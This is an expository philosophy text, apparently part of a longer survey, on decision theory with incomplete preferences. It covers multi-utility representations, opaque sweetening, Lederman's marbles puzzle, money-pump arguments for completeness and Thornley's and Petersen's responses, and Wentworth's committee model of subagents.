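Vagueness could also explain the original case. John Broome holds that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Each way of making the phrase precise might rank the two careers, but there is no fact about which way is correct. Adding $1,000 makes banking slightly better on each of them, but not by enough to rank it first on all of them. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument is consistent with this, so she argues against vagueness separately.

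Incomparability, parity and vagueness have much the same effect on the preference relation. In each case, Patricia does not determinately find either option at least as preferred as the other. Ignorance is different because her preference relation is then complete, but she does not know what it is.

### Utility functions that must all agree

An agent can have preferential gaps and still satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) develops a theory for such agents, in which a utility function gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y. The function can also give X a higher expected utility when there is a gap between X and Y. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the paper's theorems, which holds if, for example, a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

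A set of functions can do what a single function cannot. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published the best-known theorem of this kind in 2004. For lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, it states that a preference relation is reflexive, transitive, continuous and satisfies independence if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every function u in U.

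Reflexivity means that each lottery is at least as preferred as itself. Continuity means that if X ≽ Y holds for every pair in a converging sequence of pairs of lotteries, it also holds for the limit pair. If U contains only one function, or several that rank all lotteries in the same order, the preferences are complete. Otherwise, there is a gap between X and Y whenever one function in U ranks X strictly above Y and another ranks Y strictly above X.

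Suppose Patricia has two utility functions, one that gives more weight to money and one that gives more weight to creative work.

| Option | Money function | Creative function |
|---|---|---|
| Artist | 2 | 8 |
| Banker | 8 | 2 |
| Banker with an extra $1,000 | 8.1 | 2.1 |

Both functions rank the better-paid banking job above the ordinary one, so she prefers it. They still rank art and banking differently, even with the extra $1,000. If each further $1,000 adds another 0.1 to both scores, she will prefer banking to art once the raise reaches $60,000. The raise required measures the width of the gap.

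The same numbers show why the theorem needs its own version of continuity. Suppose the best life Patricia can imagine scores 10 on both functions and the worst scores 0. A ticket that gives her the best life with probability p, and otherwise the worst, scores 10p on both. She prefers being an artist if p is at most 0.2, prefers the ticket if p is at least 0.8, and has a preferential gap in between. There is no probability at which she is indifferent, so she violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity axiom, which requires one.

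Leonetti (2025) shows that a similar theorem holds for countably infinite sets of outcomes but fails for uncountable ones, which answers a question that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok left open. Gaps that come from uncertain beliefs have a similar representation. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes Truman Bewley's model, in which an agent has one utility function and several probability distributions, and weakly prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well under every distribution. If one favourable distribution is enough, her preferences are complete but not always transitive. For the same reason, Patricia's preferences would not be transitive if only one of her functions had to favour an option. She would weakly prefer banking to art, and art to better-paid banking, but not banking to better-paid banking.

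### Opaque sweetening

So far the options have been either certain or lotteries compared by a rule we assumed. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raised a puzzle about what an agent with gaps should prefer when she does not know which prize she will get. Suppose she has a gap between A and B that small improvements do not close. She prefers A⁺ to A and B⁺ to B, but has no preference between A⁺ and B or between B⁺ and A. A fair coin determines what she receives from each of two gambles.

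| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B⁺ | A⁺ |

There is a simple argument for preferring the sweetened gamble. If it gave A⁺ on heads and B⁺ on tails, it would be better than the plain one however the coin landed, and it should not matter which prize goes with which side of a fair coin. But there is also an argument that she need not prefer it. On heads she would get B⁺ instead of A, and on tails A⁺ instead of B. She does not prefer the sweetened prize in either case, so she can be certain that the sweetened gamble will not give her anything she prefers to what the plain one would have.

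In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) identify the two principles in conflict. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the dominating gamble, which here is the sweetened one. Statewise Maximality permits her not to prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which she would prefer the first gamble's outcome to the second's.

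Hare describes a decision theory for each side. Prospectism permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one utility function that fits the agent's preferences. Every such function favours the sweetened gamble, so prospectism requires the agent to choose it. Hare cautiously prefers this theory, according to *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. The alternative, deferentialism, allows the agent to use a different function in each state.

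That freedom has strange results. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes a collector who can toss a coin to win a hundred matchsticks on heads or lose one on tails. Suppose one of her utility functions values a matchstick at 0.001 and another values it at 0.999. If she uses the first for heads and the second for tails, the hundred matchsticks she could win are worth 0.1 and the one she could lose is worth 0.999. Deferentialism therefore permits her to turn down the toss, even though only matchsticks are at stake and she always wants more of them.

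Francis and Gustafsson reject two arguments for Statewise Maximality. One is that the agent may defer to her better-informed future self, who will not prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome. But suppose one gamble on a coin gives A⁺ on heads and A on tails, and another does the reverse. The agent knows that her future self will not be indifferent between their outcomes, yet she should be indifferent between the gambles now. A defender of deference would have to explain why she may adopt her future self's lack of preference but not her future self's lack of indifference.

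The other argument is that gambles matter only for the outcomes they lead to, so there is no reason to prefer a gamble that cannot lead to a preferred outcome. Francis and Gustafsson say that this leads to a cycle if it means treating every gap as neutral.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | A⁺ | B | A |
| G | A | A⁺ | B |
| H | B | A | A⁺ |

In state 1, she prefers F's outcome to G's, and in the other two states she has a preferential gap between their outcomes. If she should ignore the gaps, she should prefer F to G. By the same reasoning, she should prefer G to H and H to F, although all three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes. Someone can avoid this cycle by claiming only that she may lack a preference between F and G, not that she must prefer F.

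Francis and Gustafsson therefore add a direct argument. Someone is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if, when a fair coin decides which of them she gets, she does not mind which one heads gives her. Let C be an outcome, such as eating poison, that is worse than both A and B in every respect she cares about. There is no gap between A and C or between B and C, so ordinary reasoning about chances should apply, and she should be coin-flip indifferent between A and C and between B and C. Now suppose again that three states are equally likely.

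| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | A | B | C |
| K2 | C | B | A |
| K3 | B | C | A |
| K4 | B | A | C |

From each row to the next, two outcomes trade places, and one of them is always C. The sure-thing principle lets her ignore the state in which both gambles give the same outcome, so she is indifferent between neighbouring rows. By transitivity, she is indifferent between K1 and K4. These differ only in that A and B trade places, so she is also coin-flip indifferent between A and B. She can therefore swap the plain gamble's prizes without loss, and the sweetened gamble then gives her a better prize whichever way the coin lands.

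The argument will not persuade anyone who rejects the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. But Statewise Maximality requires giving up that principle or something like it, and it permits an agent to be indecisive about a gamble that offers better versions of the same prizes with the same probabilities. The case for Stochastic Dominance therefore seems much stronger.

### Mira's coin toss

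Lederman's own puzzle arises whichever prize goes with which side of the coin. Mira owns five marbles and five matchsticks and would like more of both. She would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or even for five. The same is true of trading two matchsticks for four marbles. In numbers this small, she values each additional marble or matchstick as much as the last, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk.

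Someone offers her a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. Her expected gain is ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1 of each. She would certainly accept a free marble and a free matchstick, so it seems she should prefer the toss to what she has. But she will get one of the two outcomes, not the average, and she prefers neither outcome to what she has.

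Lederman turns this second idea into a principle called Negative Dominance: if an agent prefers one gamble to another, she prefers at least one possible prize of the first to at least one possible prize of the second. The principle does not settle Hare's puzzle, because the agent there prefers A⁺ to A, even though the two gambles never yield those prizes on the same coin result. Negative Dominance is therefore compatible with Stochastic Dominance, while Statewise Maximality is not.

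Two weaker principles lead to the same result even if one denies that Mira should value the toss at its average. One might deny this because the average doesn't show that she gets more of one good only by losing some of the other. According to the first principle, Unidimensional Expectations, Mira is indifferent between a gamble and its average when the gamble's prizes differ in only one of the two goods. The second is independence. Consider two rolls of a fair four-sided die, with each prize written as (matchsticks, marbles).

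| Face | Die roll | Improved die roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

1. Winning or losing four matchsticks with equal chances averages out to nothing, and so does winning or losing four marbles. Mira is therefore indifferent between each of these gambles and what she has.
2. The die roll is an even mixture of the two gambles. By independence, she is indifferent between it and what she has.
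3. The improved roll adds four marbles to one prize and four matchsticks to another, so she prefers it to what she has.
4. Faces 2 and 3 of the improved roll both give four marbles, and their average is (−2, 4). Faces 1 and 4 both give four matchsticks, and their average is (4, −2). By independence, she is indifferent between the improved roll and an even chance of these two averages.

The even chance in step 4 is the original coin toss, so Mira must prefer the toss to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

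### Which principle gives way

We might try to avoid the conflict by restricting the gaps. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have studied preferences where, if two options each fall in a gap with a third, every mixture of the two does too. A similar restriction on bundles of goods would rule out Mira's preferences, because the midpoint between her two trades is (1, 1), which she prefers to what she has. Lederman finds this restriction implausible because it would allow her to have a gap over trading marbles for matchsticks but not over the reverse trade. Changing her attitude to risk or to larger quantities doesn't help much either, since Lederman proves versions of the result under much weaker assumptions.

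If Mira keeps independence, she gives up Negative Dominance, as happens when a set of utility functions represents her preferences. Suppose one function counts a matchstick as 3 and a marble as 1, and another does the reverse. Gaining four matchsticks for two marbles is worth 10 on the first function and −2 on the second, and the opposite trade is worth −2 and 10. Keeping what she has is worth 0 on both, so there is a preferential gap between it and each trade. The toss is worth 4 on both functions, so she prefers it to keeping what she has.

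Lederman worries that this seems to require Mira to care about a feature of the gamble as a whole, since no prize in it explains her preference. If someone offered her both trades and the chance to keep what she has, she might choose any of the three, and it would be odd if she had to accept a coin toss between the trades. Levi's rule avoids this oddity by forbidding her to keep what she has when both trades are available, since each of her functions ranks one of the trades above what she has. But the rule permits her to keep what she has when only one trade is available, and Lederman finds this combination hard to believe.

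Vagueness is another possible explanation. It could be determinate that one of the two trades is better for Mira than what she has, but indeterminate which. The toss might then be determinately better even though neither prize is. People who think the options really are incomparable cannot use this explanation.

Francis and Gustafsson reply more directly. In their example, a job offers either $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, or an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation linearly could reasonably prefer the fixed package to the gamble, because it is better on average in both respects, without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. This preference is easy to explain, since money and vacation are what the person cares about. On their view, it is Negative Dominance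 that gives too much weight to a global feature, how the outcomes rank overall, and too little to the reasons behind the ranking.

Mira could instead keep Negative Dominance and give up independence. Lederman shows that this leaves a fairly strong theory, which includes Stochastic Dominance. On this theory, Mira also values a gamble at its average whenever she can rank all its prizes. For example, she is indifferent between gaining one of each for certain and a coin toss that either gives her four of each or takes away two of each. But the theory has to reject step 2 or step 4 of the argument, and Lederman knows of no good explanation for why either step would fail. Attitudes like those in Allais's example can't explain it, because Mira is neutral about risk.

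Blocking step 4 also has an odd effect in a decision tree. Suppose Mira plays the improved roll in two stages. A first toss decides whether she is sure of four marbles or four matchsticks, and a second decides how many of the other good she gets or loses. Before the second toss, someone offers to replace it with its average. Whichever way the first toss lands, she is indifferent between accepting and refusing. But if she plans to accept in both cases, she has exchanged a gamble she prefers to her holdings for one she does not prefer to them.

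Giving up Negative Dominance therefore looks like the better choice. The principle is hard to doubt when preferences are complete, because "not preferred" then means "at most as preferred", and the principle only rules out preferring a gamble whose best prize is no better than the other's worst. When there is a preferential gap, "not preferred" does not mean "at most as preferred". Mira's considerations for and against each trade do not settle whether it is better, but the toss combines them so that she comes out ahead on average in both of the things she cares about.

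The same choice affects a more general argument for completeness. Tarsney and colleagues compare two lotteries that affect two people, each settled by a coin toss. The first makes one person an artist and the other a banker, with their roles depending on the toss. The second gives both a slightly improved artist's life on heads and a banker's life on tails. Each person has a better prospect under the second lottery, so it seems better overall. Yet if the two lives are incomparable, neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of the first. If we keep both Negative Dominance and the principle that what is better for everyone's prospects is better overall, the lives cannot be incomparable. But Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for someone committed to incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance.

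These puzzles count a little against gaps, since an agent with complete preferences can satisfy all the principles at once, but Lederman doubts that they count for much. The value of a bundle of dollar bills depends only on how many there are, even if there is no fact about which of two casino gambles is worth more. Similarly, trouble comparing gambles need not show anything about how their prizes compare. If Mira knew that each trade was neither better nor worse for her than keeping what she has, nor exactly as good, and nothing else was at stake, it is hard to see what reason anyone could give her for forming a preference.

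## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

Even if nobody can give Mira a reason to rank each trade against keeping what she has, a critic can still argue, as Gustafsson does, that her incomplete preferences leave her open to exploitation. This argument matters because his cases for transitivity and for the stronger forms of independence assume that preferences are complete.

### A loss that gaps allow

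Suppose Patricia has a post as an artist (A). A trader offers to swap it for a job at a bank (B). If she accepts, he will offer to swap the bank job for her old post at a salary $1,000 lower (A⁻). She knows this in advance. She prefers A to A⁻ and has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to Ruth Chang. Patricia has no preference between A and B, so she may accept the first swap. She has no preference between B and A⁻ either, so she may accept the second. If she accepts both, she has her old post back and earns $1,000 less.

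But she could also keep A, or swap once and stay at the bank. Her preferences allow the loss but don't require any step towards it, so this is not a forcing money pump. It is also a poor scheme for the trader, who may give her B for A and earn nothing.

If Patricia were indifferent between the two careers, she would prefer B to A⁻ and refuse the second swap. The loss is possible only because her gap remains after a small pay cut. Gustafsson points out that relabelling all of an expected utility maximiser's ties as gaps would make her no easier to exploit. He therefore includes in the definition of a gap that it must remain under some worsening of at least one of the options.

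Gustafsson also assumes that gaps are symmetrical in this respect. If a slightly worse artist's post still falls in a gap with banking, then a slightly worse banking job also falls in a gap with art. He reasons that a gap reflects some perplexity about the comparison, which should remain when either option gets slightly worse. A possible exception is the gap for someone who cannot compare existing with never having existed, since there is no slightly worse way of never existing. He sets this case aside because nobody's own decision could result in their never having existed.

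### The Precaution Money Pump

To turn the possible loss into a required one, Gustafsson needs a rule for agents who cannot predict their later choices from their preferences. If Patricia goes on at her first decision, she might end up with A⁻, which is worse than the post she has, A, or with B, which she does not prefer to A. Going on could make her worse off by her own preferences but not better off, so it seems she should keep A.

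Gustafsson calls the general principle Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can take X now or go on to a choice between X⁻ and Y. If she prefers X to X⁻ and does not prefer Y to X⁻, she must take X.

This precaution saves her from the Single-Souring Money Pump, but it does not help in a tree that Hammond described in 1988. There she chooses between two branches, one leading to a choice between A⁻ and B, and the other to a choice between B⁻ and A, where B⁻ is the bank job at a salary $1,000 lower. Whichever branch she takes, she may end up with a worse version of something she could have had. But she is not forced to, so the trader cannot rely on a profit.

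In the forcing version, the precaution works against Patricia. She holds A and receives up to four offers, which stop once she accepts one. A⁻⁻ is her job as an artist at a salary $2,000 lower.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ | She keeps A |

She works backwards from the last offer.

- At offer 4 she has a gap between A and B⁻, so she might accept or refuse.
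- At offer 3 she can have B, or go on and end up with A or B⁻. She likes B⁻ less than B, and she does not prefer A to B⁻. By the precaution principle, she must take B.
- At offer 2 she can have A⁻⁻, or go on and end up with B. She has a gap between these, so she might do either.
- At offer 1 she can have A⁻, or go on and end up with A⁻⁻ or B. She likes A⁻⁻ less than A⁻, and she does not prefer B to A⁻⁻. By the precaution principle, she must take A⁻.

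She therefore accepts a $1,000 pay cut, although she could have kept her full salary by refusing every offer. Gustafsson adds that if small differences in money never remove her preferential gaps, a trader can add rounds before this one and charge her a large sum at the start.

As with the cyclic professor, we might worry that this reasoning relies on Patricia choosing well after a mistake. Gustafsson removes the worry with another proof by contradiction. Suppose she could reach all four offers without an irrational choice. She might then accept or refuse offer 4, so refusing offer 3 would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach offer 3 without an irrational choice. She would have to take B there, so she might accept or refuse offer 2, and refusing offer 1 would be irrational, which is again a contradiction. Finally, suppose she could reach offer 2 but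 no further. Refusing it would be irrational, so she would accept A⁻⁻. But then she should have taken A⁻ at offer 1. In every case, refusing the first offer is irrational.

### Where the precaution principle comes from

The pump for cyclic preferences needs nothing like this principle, because a strict preference settles every choice in it. Gustafsson derives the principle from four premises, which we can apply to Patricia's choice between keeping A and going on to A⁻ or B:

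1. It is irrational to go on and then take A⁻, since she could have kept A.
2. If an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, any irrational sequence of choices contains at least one irrational choice.
3. By separability, taking A⁻ over B is not irrational, because only the options that remain matter and she prefers neither. So if she goes on and takes A⁻, the irrational choice was to go on.
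4. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact do later, although it may depend on what she expects to do. So going on is irrational even if she would then have chosen B.

Gustafsson used to reject the fourth premise. In 2016 he argued that going on is irrational if she later takes A⁻ but permissible if she later takes B. He now finds it implausible that a later event could determine whether an earlier choice was rational.

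Rabinowicz argues that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Suppose an agent is undecided between two rankings, one that puts B above A and A above A⁻, and another that puts A above A⁻ and A⁻ above B. Swapping A for B is acceptable on the first ranking, and swapping B for A⁻ is acceptable on the second, but making both swaps is unacceptable on either, since both put A above A⁻. Gustafsson objects that this agent seems to judge each swap as if it were the only one. Rabinowicz suggested changing the example so that she makes the first swap in the mistaken belief that she will keep B. Gustafsson replies that if neither choice is irrational when she makes it, the irrationality of the sequence can't guide her at any point, because she chooses one step at a time.

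That is a fair demand to make of advice, but a fault in a series of choices may not belong to any one of them. A person who gives two friends conflicting accounts of the same evening has contradicted herself, even if either account would have been acceptable alone. One can answer that the second account was the mistake, given the first. The same answer about Patricia is that taking A⁻ was the mistake, given that she had turned down A. Gustafsson excludes this answer by assuming separability, so his argument for precaution depends on that premise more heavily than its place in the list suggests.

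The more intuitive argument for the principle is that she has something to lose and nothing to gain, but it has a different weakness. At offer 3 she can take B or go on and end up with A or B⁻. Suppose she thinks A and B⁻ are equally likely if she goes on. Suppose also that the careers have the scores that Patricia's two utility functions gave them earlier, and that a pay cut of $1,000 lowers both scores by 0.1.

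| Prospect | Money function | Creative function |
|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 2 |
| Even chance of A or B⁻ | 4.95 | 4.95 |

The functions disagree, so she has a gap between taking B and going on, and her preferences about risk do not require her to accept. A differs greatly from B in ways that matter to her, and she has not judged that the differences cancel out, so the chance of A still counts. If A and B tied, the chance of A would count for nothing, and the chance of B⁻ would count decisively against going on. In discussing opaque sweetening, Francis and Gustafsson themselves objected to treating gaps as neutral.

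### A policy of remembering

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by adopting a policy of never choosing an option that she strictly disprefers to one she previously turned down.

If Patricia swaps A for B, the policy then stops her from taking A⁻. In the Precaution Money Pump, if she reaches offer 4, she has turned down B, so the policy forbids her to take B⁻ and she keeps A. Foreseeing this at offer 3, she may either take B or go on and keep A. Refusing offer 1 will therefore lead to A or B, while accepting it gives her A⁻. She prefers A to A⁻ and does not prefer A⁻ to B, so refusing has a possible advantage over accepting and no disadvantage. She should therefore refuse to pay, by the same kind of reasoning that earlier led her to pay.

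The policy works in Hammond's tree only if turning down a branch counts as turning down every outcome it leads to. If the agent takes the branch with A⁻ and B, she has turned down A, so she must choose B.

Resolute choice can make her act against her preferences, but Thornley argues that this policy never does, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what she will be offered, and she can predict her later choices. Suppose she can take A or go on to a choice between B and C, where A, B and C can now be any options.

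1. Suppose she goes on, and the policy then requires her to choose against a preference. It must forbid one option, say B, and leave her with C, although she prefers B to C.
2. The policy forbids B only if she prefers A to B.
3. By transitivity, she also prefers A to C.
4. So she prefers A to everything the later choice offers. She could foresee this, so she would have taken A and never faced the later choice.

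The same idea works in any finite tree without chance events. Her strict preferences are transitive, so they contain no cycles, and the tree must have at least one outcome to which she prefers no other. She can choose such an outcome as her target at the start and head for it. She does not prefer any outcome she turns down to this target, so the policy never forbids it. She also does not prefer any outcome she could still reach to the target, so no step goes against her preferences.

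The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that she can foresee her later choices. Suppose transitivity fails because Patricia prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If she turns down A, the policy forbids B but not C, so she has to take C even though she prefers B. Suppose instead that foresight fails, and Patricia swaps A for B without knowing that the bank is about to close and that she will then have to choose between A⁻ and A⁻⁻. The policy forbids both of these options.

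A closely related proposal, the Caprice Rule, comes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson's work on imprecise probabilities. Applied to an agent with a set of utility functions, it permits any series of choices as long as one function in the set supports them all. She may swap A for B and then B for A⁻ only if one of her functions ranks B at least as high as A, and A⁻ at least as high as B. Such a function would rank A⁻ at least as high as A, and none of hers does, so she may make either swap but not both.

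The Caprice Rule can be stricter than Thornley's policy. Suppose the earlier agent, who has two scores and no settled weights, can take a = (1, 0) or go on to choose between b = (0, 1) and c = (0.4, 0.4). She prefers neither a nor b to c, so Thornley's policy allows her to turn down both and end up with c. The Caprice Rule forbids this because no weighting of the scores puts c first. If she could have tossed a coin between a and b, she has passed up a gamble whose expected scores are both higher than c's. Thornley's policy avoids that loss only if we count the gamble among the options she turned down.

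### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Patricia may also knowingly take a gamble and lose. Suppose she turns down a sure $10 for a good bet, loses, and must then choose between getting nothing and owing $5. Read literally, Thornley's policy forbids both options, because both are worse than the $10 she turned down. To handle chance events, she has to compare whole plans rather than the remaining options.

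Sami Petersen does this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen's rule builds on a rule for single choices that Richard Bradley (2015) calls Strong Maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first rejects any option to which she strictly prefers another. She then rejects any option that ties with a rejected one, and repeats this step until there are no more to reject.

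The extra step matters only if her preferences are intransitive. Suppose she prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z, but has a gap between x and z. Ordinary maximality lets her choose z, but Strong Maximality forbids it because z is no better than the rejected y. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are strongly acyclic, so they don't have to be complete or transitive.

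Petersen's rule for sequences, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- The plan passes Strong Maximality among the plans still available.
- No plan that was available earlier was more choiceworthy than this one.

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, A⁻ meets the first condition at the later choice, because the agent has a gap between it and B. It fails the second, because she could have kept A, which she prefers to A⁻. The first condition prevents her from choosing against a present preference, so the second matters only when she is indifferent or has a gap between the remaining options. In the bet example, the plan "bet, and take nothing if I lose" was acceptable at the start, so she can still follow it after losing.

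Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if her preferences never compel her to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when her preferences allow her to. The distinction matters because unexploitability is easy to achieve. Petersen proves that even a myopic agent is unexploitable under certainty if her preferences are strongly acyclic and she applies Strong Maximality to each choice.

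This is consistent with Gustafsson's argument, because his pump forces only an agent who looks ahead and follows the precaution principle. A myopic Patricia refuses the first two offers because she prefers A to A⁻. She may then take B, keep A, or refuse B and take B⁻. In this tree she never pays to keep her own post, though she may get a worse version of the bank job than the one she was offered.

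To be opportunistic, an agent has to look ahead. A naive agent can apply Dynamic Strong Maximality to the available plans at each point. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which requires her to predict her later choices, but she can't predict them from her preferences when there is a preferential gap between the options. Rabinowicz proposed that she consider each possible later choice separately. If Patricia assumes that she would take A⁻ at the later choice, she should keep A now. If she assumes that she would take B, she may keep A or go on. She then compares the results of both cases and can plan to end up with A or B, but not A⁻.

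Splitting sometimes fails when combined with Strong Maximality alone. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* attributes this to backward induction comparing only the options at one point in the tree. A⁻ is acceptable there beside B, but because Strong Maximality violates beta, A⁻ may be unacceptable once A is also available, even though B remains acceptable. Adding the comparison with earlier plans solves the problem.

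| Agent | Rule | Under certainty | Under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Opportunistic | Opportunistic if the chance of an event does not depend on what she plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated, with splitting | Strong Maximality | Not always opportunistic | Not always opportunistic |
| Sophisticated, with splitting | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Opportunistic | Opportunistic even if the chance does depend on her plans |

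The chance of an event can depend on an agent's later plans if, for example, someone predicts what she will do and arranges the event accordingly. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents, who by definition never carry out a plan that looked worse at an earlier point.

Under certainty, the result for naive agents nearly follows from the definition, and Petersen calls it unsurprising. An agent who follows a rule forbidding plans that were worse from the start will not carry out such a plan. A proof is needed to show that the two conditions fit together, so that a plan the agent accepts now will still be acceptable when she has to act on it. Petersen shows that, under certainty, the agent can reach all and only the outcomes that Strong Maximality would permit if she could choose from the whole tree at once.

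The results under uncertainty also assume that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same and that she values a plan by its expected utility on each of her utility functions. They therefore do not help the ticket-holder who violates independence. By the time she has to toss the coin, she strictly prefers the sure million, and Dynamic Strong Maximality never requires an agent to act against a strict preference.

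### Why should a lost option matter?

Gustafsson objects that these rules make an agent care about options she no longer has. When Patricia chooses between A⁻ and B, she can no longer have A. In his view, her earlier chance to have A is a sunk cost, and only her preference between the remaining options should guide her.

Gustafsson discusses the idea under the name of the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows the plan she has adopted unless she prefers not to. He accepts that this would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan. Suppose Patricia plans to refuse all four offers and has reached the last one, where she can keep A or take B⁻. She never preferred keeping A to taking B⁻. Her only reason for not planning to take B⁻ was that she could have had B. B is no longer available, so that reason has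 lapsed and she may take B⁻.

Loomes and Sugden have suggested that an agent can protect herself by avoiding choices she would regret. Gustafsson replies that if Patricia goes from A to B to A⁻, she should regret giving up A rather than the later choice, in which she only turned down a job that she did not prefer. He also does not think she can rule out A⁻ by assuming that her earlier choice was rational. At the last choice she has nothing further to predict, so it is hard to see why the rationality of an earlier choice should matter to her.

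These replies make a good case that taking A⁻ would not be irrational at that point. But Patricia only has to decline A⁻ to avoid the money pump, even if taking it would be permissible. Her preferences leave the choice open, so she must settle it in some other way, and checking what she has turned down is no worse than tossing a coin. Honouring a sunk cost is usually a mistake because it leads people to choose something worse than another option they still have, as when they sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Patricia can take B without giving up anything she prefers to it. Gustafsson himself says that the Conservative Approach conflicts with separability only when it is presented as a requirement.

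His argument must therefore apply to an agent who is free to take A⁻ but is certain that she will not. Gustafsson says it does, because his argument for the precaution principle assumes nothing about what she believes she will choose. She could go on, certain that she will choose B, and then choose A⁻ after all. Her preferences and earlier beliefs would be the same as in the case where she chooses B. The sequence would still be irrational, so going on must have been irrational, and by the fourth premise it is irrational even when she does choose B.

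This is the least convincing part of the case for completeness. In the imagined sequence, Patricia was certain of something false about herself. A driver who turns down a free map because she has excellent reason to think she knows the way may later have to buy one. She then pays for something she could have had for free, but she was mistaken, not irrational. If Patricia has good grounds for expecting to choose B, we can say the same of her, and we no longer have good reason to think the sequence must be irrational. Without that claim, we can't conclude anything about the Patricia who expects to take B and does.

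Gustafsson can ask what those grounds could be, given that nothing in the agent's preferences favours B. A long record of sticking to her plans would be enough. We often predict how people will settle choices that their preferences leave open, and people can make the same predictions about themselves. As Gustafsson notes, Rabinowicz stressed something close to this when he discussed the approach in 1995, namely that it is rational to expect to keep to one's plan, whether or not departing from it would be irrational.

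If an agent with gaps in her preferences has no such habit and no idea what she would do, she does risk paying for nothing by going on, so caution seems sensible in the Single-Souring Money Pump. The argument therefore gives her a reason to adopt a policy for choices her preferences leave open, and a reason to close the gaps only if she cannot adopt one.

### The same menu after different pasts

Under these rules, a preference relation alone can't represent which options an agent may choose, because that also depends on what the agent has already turned down. *Why Not Subagents?* uses the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. Suppose two diners with these preferences must choose between mushroom and anchovy. The first turned down pepperoni earlier, and the second was never offered it. Under Thornley's policy, the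 first diner must take anchovy, while the second may take either.

The two diners have the same preferences and the same remaining options, so no relation over pizzas can explain why they may choose differently. If the relation ranks anchovy above mushroom, a rule based only on that relation and the current menu wrongly forbids the second diner to take mushroom. If it doesn't, the rule wrongly allows the first diner to take mushroom. A choice function can't explain the difference either, because it assigns only one set of permissible options to the menu {mushroom, anchovy}, and the two diners have different permissible options.

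In Hammond's terms, an agent who follows Dynamic Strong Maximality under certainty satisfies consequentialism, since the outcomes she may reach depend only on the outcomes available in the whole tree. She violates consistency in subtrees, because she may choose mushroom when that choice is the whole tree but not after refusing pepperoni. Unlike the resolute ticket-holder, who violated the same premise by overriding a preference, the diner has no preference to override.

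Her original preference relation still represents what she does if we apply it to the whole tree, since it implies that she may end up with pepperoni or anchovy but not mushroom. To predict a later step, we also need to know what she has turned down or, when chance is involved, which plans were available to her. Someone who arrives when only mushroom and anchovy are left could know her preferences perfectly and still not know whether she may order the mushroom.

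## Whether agents with gaps come to act on a complete ordering

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid sure losses if it takes account of the options it has turned down. But each choice it settles this way rules out some later ones, and it might gain by settling them all in advance. Either process could leave it acting as though it had a complete ordering. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued on both sides of this question.

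### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth describes a pizza buyer that is a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, each regardless of the other topping. The committee accepts a trade only if neither member objects. It will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both, but it will never trade pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. An indifferent buyer would swap back and forth between the two for free, whereas the committee keeps whichever it has.

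A committee can represent any transitive strict preferences over finitely many options. Each member has a utility function, and the committee prefers one option to another when every member ranks it higher. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed, which is two for the pizza buyer. The members' utility functions play the same role as the money and creative functions that together represented Patricia's preferences.

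Wentworth thinks markets work like this too. A trade goes through only if no trader loses by it. The trades a market will accept therefore depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which in turn depends on past trades. Two markets that hold the same goods can respond differently to the same offer, and no single utility function over goods explains both responses.

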